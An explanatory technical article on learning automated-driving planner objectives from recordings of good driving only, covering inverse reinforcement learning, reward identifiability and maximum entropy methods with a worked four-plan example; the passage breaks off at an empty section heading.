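# Learning driving objectives from demonstrations of good driving only

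## How planners choose between plans and what driving records contain

An automated car's motion planner computes where the car should be over the next few seconds. Many planners generate several possible motions, score each one, and follow the one with the best score. The scoring function therefore determines the car's priorities, such as how much faster a trip must be to justify driving closer to the car ahead. Engineers can write this function by hand or try to learn it from recordings of people driving well. To learn it, they often use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a person's goals from their actions.

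Such recordings show almost nothing except good driving. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) describes them as single-class data, with examples of acceptable behaviour but too few of unacceptable behaviour. This is a problem because the learned function has to tell the two apart.

### From a traffic scene to a chosen plan

Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide planning into stages. Route planning finds the roads to the destination. Behaviour planning chooses a manoeuvre, such as following, yielding or changing lane, and trajectory planning turns the manoeuvre into an exact motion. A function that compares whole motions can handle much of both later stages, because choosing between a motion that overtakes and one that stays behind also determines the manoeuvre.

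A plan, or trajectory, is a sequence of positions and speeds for the car. In Xiong and colleagues' set-up, it covers four seconds in steps of a twentieth of a second. The differences between steps give the car's acceleration and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting. The scorer is the function that gives each plan its number. Its inputs are the plan, a map with the lanes, the drivable area and the route, the state of the traffic lights, and the motion of other road users over the same four seconds. A real car has to forecast that motion, but Xiong and colleagues treat it as known.

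PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written rules, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it after finding that no single target speed suited every scene: one value made the car either aggressive or too slow, depending on where it was. So PDM-Closed tries five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and combines each with three positions in the lane (on the centre line, or a metre to either side). The resulting 15 plans are its candidate set. It assumes that every other road user keeps its present speed and direction, simulates how the car would actually follow each plan for four seconds, and scores the simulated motions for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. The highest score wins. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives that last step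 as a formula,

τ* = argmax s(τ, o), taken over all τ in the candidate set,

where τ is a plan, o is what the car observes, s is the scorer and τ* is the plan the car drives.

The generator and the scorer limit each other. *CLOVER* (2026) notes that the generator determines which behaviours are available, so even the best scorer cannot pick a plan that was never proposed. A weak scorer, in turn, can pick a poor plan from a good set. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of a substantial gap between the plan that planners select and the best one they proposed. The scorer also has to reject unsafe plans. In the training scenes that Li and colleagues used, 16.6% of the plans from DiffusionDrive, a recent generator, failed the collision check, as did 8.4% of those from MeanFuser, another recent generator.

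Two test environments, nuPlan and NAVSIM, recur throughout this literature. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, which combines a large collection of recorded driving with a simulator. In its closed-loop tests, the car follows its own plans, so each plan affects the situations it faces next. The other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or react to the car through a simple car-following rule. The score runs from 0 to 100. According to *Mosaic* (2026), it is a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort, which a serious violation reduces to zero. NAVSIM builds on nuPlan but simulates a single four-second plan, with no reaction from other road users. It scores the plan's outcome rather than its distance from what the human driver did, so more than one manoeuvre can count as right, as *Reasoning models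 do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) points out.

### Objectives, features and weights

A scorer expresses an objective, which defines which motions are better than others and by how much. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare the different names for this objective in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Researchers in reinforcement learning maximise a reward, while engineers in planning and control minimise a cost, and multiplying by minus one converts either into the other. Strictly, a reward applies to one time step, and a plan's total reward is the sum over its steps.

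Most objectives depend on features, which are measured properties of a plan. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) lists the features used in Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. They include distance from the lane centre, curvature, speed, acceleration, jerk and distance to the closest obstacle. A linear objective multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so the weights determine how much of one feature the planner will trade for a certain amount of another.

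Suppose a car is on a road with a limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h), with another car ahead. Two features describe its plans. "Closeness" is the number of seconds by which the time gap falls short of 2 s, the time gap being how long the car would take to reach the point where the car ahead is now. "Delay" is the number of metres per second by which the car stays below the limit. The candidate set holds four plans:

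| Plan | What the car does | Closeness (s) | Delay (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows at a safe gap, a little below the limit; the human driver did this | 0 | 2 |
| B | Follows slightly closer and slightly faster; also fine | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | Tailgates at the limit | 1.5 | 0 |
| D | Stops in a live lane | 0 | 15 |

The objective, written as a cost, is

cost = w1 × closeness + w2 × delay,

and the planner drives the plan with the lowest cost. To learn this objective is to find w1 and w2. The remarks in the second column are for the reader only. A learning method gets the numbers, together with the fact that the driver did A.

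### Why engineers turned to demonstrations

Somebody has to choose the weights, and a working planner has many more than two. Karnchanachari and colleagues, for example, set the weights in nuPlan's closed-loop score by hand, giving 5 to time to collision, 5 to progress, 4 to keeping the speed limit and 2 to comfort, based on how important they thought each was. Choosing weights takes much longer for a planner that must drive. Fan and colleagues report that engineers at Apollo needed thousands of driving scenarios or more, in simulation and on the road, to evaluate one set of parameters. The engineers would tune for simple scenes first and then move to harder ones, where a failure could mean new parameters and another round of tuning. Features that rise and fall together made tuning harder, because they can leave the tuned planner unstable.

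Long tuning does not guarantee sensible weights either. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for cars trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. Eight teams described their design process to them, and all eight had written a linear or nearly linear function and adjusted it until the trained car behaved to their satisfaction. For the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a trip that ends in a crash halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. Even the strictest of the nine would rate driving above staying parked for a driver who crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. All nine functions were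 used in research, not in cars on sale, and one was for a racing game. Still, weights tuned by eye can produce tolerable behaviour in the scenes that the designer watched and imply an absurd trade-off elsewhere.

Demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving treated as examples of what to do, offer a way round this. Good drivers regularly make the trade-offs without stating them. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) call manual tuning "a tedious task" and use human driving to set the reward function automatically. In *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024) adjust a planner's weights until its simulated driving comes close to a limited number of expert recordings.

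IRL is the general form of the idea. It infers the objective that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or at least likely. The main alternative is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to output the driver's actions directly. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe cloning as learning "how" an expert acts and IRL as learning "why". Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A clone of the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. Cloning also suffers from covariate shift, in which small errors take the car into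 situations the expert never met, where its errors grow. An inferred objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations, but it can serve directly as the scorer in the pipeline of proposing and selecting plans.

### What driving logs contain

The recordings come mostly from fleets of sensor-equipped cars. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues collected 1,282 hours in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They told their drivers to drive naturally and safely along preset routes. They left out night and heavy rain, which would have degraded the automatic labelling of other road users. They also excluded automated driving because a planner might imitate its less desirable behaviour. Such data is therefore one-sided partly by design, since people who want a planner to copy good driving have good reason to record only that.

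Bad driving is also scarce in the records because things rarely go wrong. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched about 6.4 million miles of logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual and difficult situations, such as an animal on the road, a cyclist losing control or a vehicle cutting in aggressively. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers reduced that to about 0.03% of the total. The recorded car presumably coped with most of these situations, so recorded bad driving is probably even rarer. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls collisions, near-misses and rare rule violations "exceedingly sparse" in real logs, and *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) describes nuPlan and two other widely used collections as providing only safe driving. Crash reports exist, but they are written descriptions without the second-by-second positions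 that a scorer needs.

When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human recordings in nuPlan's closed-loop test, with all other traffic replayed too, the humans scored 94 out of 100. The missing six points may reflect small lapses by the drivers or strict scoring, and the two cannot be separated from the single score. Either way, the lapses that matter most to a scorer are the ones near a limit, and the logs contain little driving near limits. Li and colleagues observe that an expert rarely approaches the boundary of a rule, so a model trained on the expert's logs lacks examples of approaching one.

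### Two gaps in the evidence

In the example, the log contains only plan A. Nobody has labelled C or D unacceptable, so a method that learns from the log has no examples of plans that a scorer should reject. Nobody has labelled B acceptable either. A driver can follow only one plan at a time, and the same driver might well have chosen B on another day.

A plan the driver did not follow may still be good. Treating every such plan as bad would supply the missing bad examples, but it would put B in the same class as C and D. Fan and colleagues note that an expert may steer round an obstacle on the left or on the right, and that either can appear in recordings of real driving. Human ratings collected by Xu and colleagues also support judging unchosen plans separately. At the critical moment of each difficult scene, trained raters gave three possible plans marks from 0 to 10, where 6 is the minimum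 for a plan to count as safe and feasible. The best plan in a scene never got less than 6, while marks for the other two ranged widely, with many below 6, especially for the lowest-ranked plan. The raters had to pick one good plan and two different ones that might be worse, so their marks cannot be used to estimate how often an unchosen plan is fine in ordinary traffic, but they do show that plans other than the best one have to be judged one by one.

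Closeness to the recorded path is also a poor test of whether a plan is good. Xu and colleagues compared 19 entries to a public competition that used their data and found only a mild link between closeness to the recorded path and the raters' judgement. One entry was among the closest to the recorded paths but ranked well down the list on the ratings. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) stresses that a plan can resemble the expert's in shape and still be unsafe in the same traffic. A difference of a few centimetres may determine whether a car hits an obstacle.

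### Ranking plans and accepting them

A planner that picks the best-scoring plan will pick one even when every plan is bad. If the generator had proposed only C and D, the planner would have tailgated or stopped in a live lane, whichever had the lower cost. Ranking plans doesn't require a threshold on the cost, but deciding whether any of them is acceptable does. That threshold can't be inferred from the planner's choice, because adding 100 to the cost of all four plans would leave the choice unchanged.

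Designers of hand-written planners decide for themselves when a plan is too bad to use. PDM-Closed ranks its 15 plans, but if even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, it discards the ranking and brakes hard. This fallback is much like plan D, and is acceptable only because the alternative is a crash. *LLM-Assist* (2024) adds a threshold to the same planner's scores. When the best score falls below it, the system treats the scene as one the rules cannot handle and passes it to a language model.

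A learner that has only good demonstrations might set the threshold from them, for instance at the worst score any of them received. Every demonstration would then pass, but whether C and D would fail depends entirely on the objective that produced the scores. An objective that gave all four plans the same score would pass C and D too.

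## Why good driving fits many different objectives

Many different objectives can make the same recorded driving optimal, and some of them are useless. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) worked out the whole set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour in a simplified decision problem. They called the problem of having so many fitting rewards degeneracy. The set is large even when the learner knows exactly what the expert would do in every situation, so more recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem.

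### The condition for a reward to fit

The simplified problem has N states and a handful of actions. A state includes everything about the situation that matters to the decision. Each action leads to other states with known probabilities, and a policy assigns an action to every state. The reward depends only on the state, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

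Label the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. The expert's policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

which is the form that appears in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. R is a column of N rewards, one for each state. P₁ is an N-by-N table, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the expert's action leads from state i to state j. Pₐ is the same table for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality has to hold in all N rows.

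The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R converts rewards into long-run values. Under the expert's policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. P₁V is then the value the expert can expect one step ahead, and PₐV is the expected value after taking action a once and then returning to the expert's policy. The condition requires that a one-step deviation never leads to a higher expected value. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start the proof from the standard rule that an optimal action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate reward is the same for every action here, so it drops out.

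For example, a car might have two states, moving and stopped. Driving always leads to "moving", braking always leads to "stopped", and the expert always drives. The matrix condition then reduces to R(moving) ≥ R(stopped) for any γ. Rewards of 5 for moving and −3 for stopped satisfy it, and so do 1 and 0.999.

Setting R to zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is then zero for any tables P₁ and Pₐ. This reward makes the expert's policy optimal because it makes every policy optimal. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one replaces ≥ with > and excludes zero. But according to Skanda Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, Ng and Russell thought this insufficient because rewards arbitrarily close to zero still qualify. Multiplying a valid R by a millionth shrinks the left-hand side without changing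 its sign. They therefore added a preference for rewards that clearly separate the expert's action from the next best, and a penalty on large rewards.

Shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change which plan a planner chooses if it simply takes the highest score. Shrinking only one part of the objective can make it choose a worse plan, as the four plans from the motorway example show.

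### What one good plan reveals about two weights

The driver followed plan A. For A to have the lowest cost, the weights on closeness (w1) and delay (w2) must satisfy one inequality for each alternative:

- against B, 2w2 ≤ 0.2w1 + w2, so w1 must be at least 5 times w2;
- against C, 2w2 ≤ 1.5w1, so w1 must be at least 1.33 times w2;
- against D, 2w2 ≤ 15w2, so w2 can't be negative.

The comparison with C adds no constraint beyond those from the other two. Any weights with w2 ≥ 0 and w1 ≥ 5w2 fit, so the range of possible weights is unlimited.

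| Weights (w1, w2) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Cost of D | Best plan | Best plan without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any | either |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | A or D | D |
| (6, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | 9 | 15 | A | C |
| (100, 1) | 2 | 21 | 150 | 15 | A | D |

The weights (0, 0) give the zero reward again. With (1, 0), delay isn't penalized, so stopping in a live lane is as good as what the driver did. Requiring a unique best plan rules out both but still allows (1, 0.000001), under which A beats D by about a hundred-thousandth of a point. Any small error in measuring that gap would be larger than the gap itself.

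The weights (6, 1) and (100, 1) are more troubling because neither is obviously unreasonable. Both choose A by a definite margin, and the recording of A supports them equally, but they lead to different driving when A is unavailable. If only A is gone, a planner with weights (6, 1) chooses B, which is perfectly good, while a planner with weights (100, 1) stops in the lane. If a lorry pulls in and only C and D remain, the first planner tailgates and the second still stops.

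A more flexible objective increases this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a reward function can always give some positive reward to the expert's action and zero to everything else. A neural network could learn to score A as 1 and B, C and D as 0. It would reproduce the recording exactly but rate driving slightly closer no better than stopping in traffic.

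Recordings of different scenes help rule out some weights. Suppose the same driver, on another day, accepts a gap 0.4 s too short in order to cut the delay from 8 m/s to 3 m/s. Then 0.4w1 + 3w2 ≤ 8w2, so w1 is at most 12.5 times w2, which rules out (100, 1). But the remaining range still includes the ratio of 10, where the switch between tailgating and stopping occurs. The upper limit exists only because the driver gave up some of the gap. If a driver always keeps two full seconds, there is no upper limit, so a log of the most careful driving fits an objective with any weight on closeness, however large.

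### Changing a reward without changing behaviour

Some of this freedom has a regular structure. Potential shaping, which researchers have known about since the 1990s, adds a term to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, assigns any number you like to each state. Along a sequence of moves, the +γΦ from one step cancels the −Φ from the next once the discounting is applied, and over an unlimited future only −Φ of the starting state is left. Every course of action from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays best.

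If the potential is −10 in the overtaking lane and 0 in the ordinary lane, and γ is close to 1, the car loses about 10 points when it enters the overtaking lane and regains them when it leaves. These changes cancel over a whole trip, so a driver who plans that far ahead overtakes exactly as before. But a planner that looks only four seconds ahead may count the loss and not the gain. Two objectives that are equivalent over a long journey can therefore lead to different driving when the planner has a short horizon.

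*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the other changes to rewards that do not affect behaviour. One of them, called S′-redistribution, applies when an action has several possible outcomes and the reward depends on which one occurs. It raises the reward for some outcomes and lowers it for others while keeping the average the same. Suppose that hard braking on a dry road stops the car cleanly nine times in ten and makes it slide once in ten. Rewards of 1 for a clean stop and −9 for a slide average zero, as do rewards of −1 for a clean stop and 9 for a slide. On dry roads the two sets of rewards produce the same decisions about when to brake, even though the second set rewards sliding.

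How much the objective can vary depends on how the expert chooses actions. If the expert always takes an optimal action, Skalse and colleagues show that the learner can give the states almost any values, provided that optimal actions exactly achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. If the expert sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, the learner can infer the size of the gaps from the frequencies. The objective can then vary only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This is a problem for anyone collecting demonstrations of good driving, because the expert's lapses carry the information about how bad the alternatives are.

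The reward can also take almost any value in states the expert never enters, as long as entering them doesn't become better than staying out. For example, an objective could give a high reward for driving along the pavement if it also gave a large enough penalty for mounting the kerb. That objective would be consistent with every recording of good driving, but under it, a car that had swerved onto the pavement to avoid a crash would do best to stay there.

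### What it takes to identify a reward

Cao and colleagues measured the remaining freedom for an expert who chooses with some randomness. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, weighted by a number λ. Given the resulting policy π, one can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then fits:

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

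Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, there are 5,000 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the 5 actions add up to 1 in each state, so a full description of the policy supplies only 4,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,000 values free. Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that behaviour combines the reward the expert gets now with the reward the expert expects later.

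To tell the two apart, the learner needs to see the same preferences under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts are enough to recover the reward up to an added constant if they share that reward but differ enough, in a precise sense, in their discount factors or in how their actions change the world. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test. A matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2N − 1, one less than its number of columns. In their experiments, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, and its moves went astray at random. They recovered the true reward up to a constant from experts facing two different levels of randomness, and also from experts with two different discount factors.

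When a task has a deadline, one expert's behaviour can take the place of two experts'. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with a fixed end and a reward that doesn't change over time. Near the end only immediate rewards matter to the expert, while earlier on the future matters too, so the expert's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues extended the result to actions with uncertain outcomes. They found that the expert must be able to reach every state in some common number of steps, and that the possible sequences of actions must be varied enough.

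A learner that can choose the environments in which it watches an agent needs only a few of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for this case, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The paper separates differences between rewards that could never affect behaviour in any environment, such as a change of scale, from differences that haven't yet shown up in the environments observed.

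### How far driving logs meet the conditions

None of these theorems comes from driving data, but it is fairly clear what data they would require. Fleet recordings contain some of the necessary variety. In nuPlan, for instance, other motorists may respond differently to a merging car in Boston than in Singapore. But nuPlan has no heavy rain, which changes how a car brakes and would have shown the same preferences under different physics, and no log records a driver's discount factor. The drivers also differ between cities. If people keep longer gaps in one city, the cause may be the traffic or their preferences, and the theorems assume that the preferences are the same.

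Small differences between environments are of limited use even when they pass the test. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated behaviour could cause large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert could replace several if the environment changes while the reward stays the same. By that reasoning, if we had recordings of one driver in dry weather, adding hours of the same driver on the same roads in snow would narrow down the objective more than adding the same number of hours in dry weather.

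A harder obstacle is that the formula above uses the logarithm of each action's probability, so the method depends most on the rare actions that are missing from records of good driving. The theorems require a known, nonzero probability for every action in every state. But good drivers almost never steer into oncoming traffic, so their records contain no examples of it. The records can't be used to tell whether its probability is one in a million or one in a trillion, yet the implied rewards differ by nearly 14λ.

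Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state has even one exogenous variable, meaning a part that develops on its own whatever the agent does, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully. A traffic light on a fixed timer is an example. An objective could add a bonus whenever the light is red, and no behaviour would reveal it because the driver can't influence the light. The bonus doesn't change the ranking of plans made at the same moment, because they all get it. But it makes a fixed threshold for acceptable plans unreliable, since every plan made at a red light would score higher than it should.

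Restricting the objective to a weighted sum of features makes it much easier to identify. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states and an exogenous variable, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, where full identification needed 799. Once they told the learner which three features the reward depended on, it identified the weights exactly. This favours the linear objectives common in planning, provided the engineers have listed the right features. That is hard to do in traffic, because drivers may care about things nobody has thought to measure.

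### Choosing among rewards that fit

When many rewards fit the demonstrations, a method still has to choose a reward or a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups existing approaches by how they do this. Many use any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Some look for the policy that does best in the worst case across the fitting rewards, which can be very cautious and is generally hard to compute. Others give each fitting reward a weight in advance and minimise the policy's weighted average shortfall.

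Lazzati and Metelli favour the average, but they find a flaw in the most popular way of weighting, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others, so this weighting favours certain behaviour even before any demonstrations. Their alternative favours no policy in advance. They then take the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the fitting set and plan with that single reward. One reward is enough because a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average over many rewards equals its total under the average reward. They derive an explicit formula for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone.

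The four plans show how much the average can depend on the bounds. Averaging all the pairs that fit the recording of A, with both weights limited to the range from −1 to 1, gives about (0.67, 0.067), at which C and D score exactly the same. Measuring closeness in tenths of a second, with the same limits, moves the average to a ratio of 13.75 in the original units. A planner choosing between only C and D will then stop, even though the driver did nothing different. Lazzati and Metelli's weighting improves on uniform weighting by addressing bias between policies, but any average still uses a convention to settle what the recordings left open.

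Another option is to keep the uncertainty by computing a probability distribution over rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that IRL in practical applications, including driving, has generally produced a single estimate of the reward. A planner can use the distribution to avoid choices that are bad under any plausible reward, or to decide which demonstration to ask for next. They tested the method on tasks that included a simulated highway. In the motorway example, it could show that the order of C and D is uncertain, which is more useful than a confident guess. Bajgar and colleagues also recommend training the method with some data from outside the expert's driving, since uncertainty matters most in situations the expert didn't cover.

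### When the model of the driver is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner knows how the driver's choices follow from the driver's objective. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal and that their mistakes rarely fit the usual noise models. Skalse and Abate study this mismatch in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

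One possible mismatch is that the theory above discounts by the same factor at every step, while real drivers may not. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that rewards which produce identical behaviour under one way of discounting can have different optimal policies under another. This happens with potential shaping because its terms cancel only if the γ in the shaping formula matches the agent's γ. Otherwise, every step leaves a remainder whose size depends on the agent's route. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor may therefore pick a reward that only appears equivalent to the driver's.

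Mistakes about which plans the driver considered can be just as damaging. Suppose the driver's true weights are (2, 1), which make B slightly better than A, but the driver chose A because they never considered B. A learner that assumes the driver considered all four plans will infer that w1 is at least 5 times w2. This rules out the true objective, which ordinary ambiguity would have left in the set of objectives that fit the driving.

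Treating demonstrations as optimal can also create false precision. If the driver follows A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and the learner treats both choices as optimal, then A and B must be equally good and the ratio of the weights must be exactly 5. A planner with that ratio would choose tailgating over stopping. But a driver with weights of (100, 1) who drifted a little close on Tuesday through inattention would have produced the same two recordings. Models that allow for errors, such as maximum entropy IRL, avoid such an exact conclusion, but they make their own assumptions about which errors are likely.

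### Where imitation is enough

A planner may not need the driver's true objective to choose well. Skalse and colleagues state formally that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same result in the intended use. One such use is computing an optimal policy for the environment in which the expert drove. In the example, with any weights that make A the unique best plan, the planner chooses A when all four plans are available, and it still does if C or D is removed. On an ordinary stretch of motorway, it doesn't matter which of these weights the learner found.

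Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards learned from experts in some environments produce optimal behaviour in a new one if and only if watching another expert there would not further narrow the set of fitting rewards. The new environment can look quite different from the earlier ones. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with a random wind, and because the wind was an exogenous variable, the reward was unidentifiable. After four experts had been observed in four different wind conditions, more experts added no information about the reward, and the learned reward produced optimal behaviour in new wind conditions.

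A motorway scene without plan A fails that test, because the driver's next choice would have distinguished (6, 1) from (100, 1). Whenever the generator leaves out the plan a good driver would have taken, the scorer has to rank the remaining plans using the part of the objective that the demonstrations did not determine.

A change in physics can be worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards may differ by S′-redistribution, the learned reward for an action can average to any value in a new environment where the action's outcomes have different probabilities. Suppose that hard braking on ice leads to a slide half the time. The rewards of 1 for a clean stop and −9 for a slide now average −4, while the rewards of −1 and 9 average +4, even though the two pairs were indistinguishable on dry roads. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome, so an objective with a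 few sensible features is less vulnerable, but an unrestricted neural network is fully vulnerable.

For this reason, economists have long wanted to estimate people's preferences rather than their habits. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been very high for so long that past purchases offered little direct evidence of what a tax cut would do. Researchers had to predict its effect by estimating what buyers cared about. A planner has to make the same kind of prediction in emergencies, which are so rare in driving logs that a learned objective can match good drivers' choices almost everywhere and still be wrong in most emergencies.

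## Maximum entropy learning and the role of the alternative plans

When several objectives make a good driver's plan the best one, maximum entropy IRL favors those under which that plan stands out from the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers' routes. It converts the scores of the available plans into probabilities and finds the objective's weights that make the driver's actual choice most probable. An objective that scores all plans the same still makes that choice optimal, but it fits worse than the others because it makes every other choice just as probable.

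### From average features to probabilities

If a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features, a model whose plans match the driver's average features earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Many probability distributions over plans match these averages, but some favour particular plans for no reason found in the data. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow.

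To find it, let pᵢ be the probability of plan i and fᵢ its list of features. The task is to maximise −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ while keeping Σ pᵢfᵢ equal to the demonstrated average and Σ pᵢ equal to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each condition: w for the features and μ for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + w·fᵢ + μ = 0,

so pᵢ is proportional to exp(w·fᵢ). The multipliers w entered only to enforce the averages, but they double as the weights of a reward function, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If w·fᵢ is the plan's score, dividing by the total gives the form that planners use:

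P(plan) = exp(score of the plan) / Σ exp(score), summed over the candidate set.

If the objective is a cost, the score is the negative of that cost. Plans with equal scores are equally likely, and one extra point makes a plan about 2.7 times as likely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on this formula, as do DriveIRL and TreeIRL, two planners that have driven cars on public roads.

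The formula treats the outcome of a plan as certain. Gleave and Toyer describe a choice between a slow, safe route and a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half. If one multiplies the probability of each outcome into the formula, the score of a lucky trip along the shortcut falls by only log 2, or about 0.7 points. The model may then predict that a sensible agent takes the shortcut. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this by modelling the choice of each action given only what the agent knows at the time. Planners can also score each plan on averages over several possible outcomes. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) predict three ways in which the surrounding traffic might respond to each plan and average the safety features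 over them.

Training maximises the log-likelihood, which adds up, over all recorded scenes,

score of the driver's plan − log Σ exp(score).

Its gradient with respect to the weights is

features of the driver's plan − Σ P(plan) × features of the plan,

or demonstrated features minus the features the model expects. When the two match on average, training stops. With a linear objective, the log-likelihood has no false peaks on which the search could get stuck.

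In the motorway example, this criterion separates weights that all fitted the recording of plan A equally well. The weights (0, 0) give A a probability of 0.25, and (1, 0), which ignore delay, give it 0.33. With (6, 1) the probability is 0.55, and with (100, 1) it is almost 1. The criterion therefore ranks the useless objectives lowest, but it ranks (100, 1) highest, even though those weights rate stopping in a live lane as better than closing up on the car ahead. Scaling up either of the last two pairs would raise the probability further, so this recording alone does not limit the size of the weights.

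### What training does to the plans not chosen

Suppose training has reached the weights (4, 1). The last column of the table shows how much the log-likelihood would change for each point added to a plan's score. It equals 1 − P for the driver's plan and −P for each of the others.

| Plan | Cost | Probability | Change per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the driver's plan | 2 | 0.45 | +0.55 |
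| B, slightly closer and faster | 1.8 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| C, tailgating | 6 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| D, stopping in a live lane | 15 | 0.00 | −0.00 |

Training therefore raises the score of A and lowers the scores of B, C and D, much as it would if someone had labelled those three plans as bad. The only evidence against them, however, is that the driver did something else. The method uses these alternative plans for contrast because it has no examples of bad driving.

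Maximum entropy learning pushes mostly against the wrong plan. The pressure on each unchosen plan is proportional to its current probability, so about 98% of it falls on B, which is acceptable, and almost none on stopping in the lane. One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 1 raises the weight on closeness from 4 to 4.12 and lowers the weight on delay from 1 to 0.44. A is now more likely than B, by 0.59 to 0.40, but the ratio of the closeness weight to the delay weight has risen from 4 to 9.4. At a ratio of 10 the planner switches from tailgating to stopping, so a comparison between two good plans has almost changed which of two bad ones the car would choose.

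More data can correct part of this. If good drivers follow B as often as A in such scenes, a large log will contain both, and training will stop lowering B's probability once the model rates the two plans equally likely. The method in effect estimates how often drivers choose each plan. Predicting human drivers requires this, but planning also requires knowing which plans are acceptable, and a plan can be acceptable even if good drivers seldom use it.

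### Dependence on the candidate set

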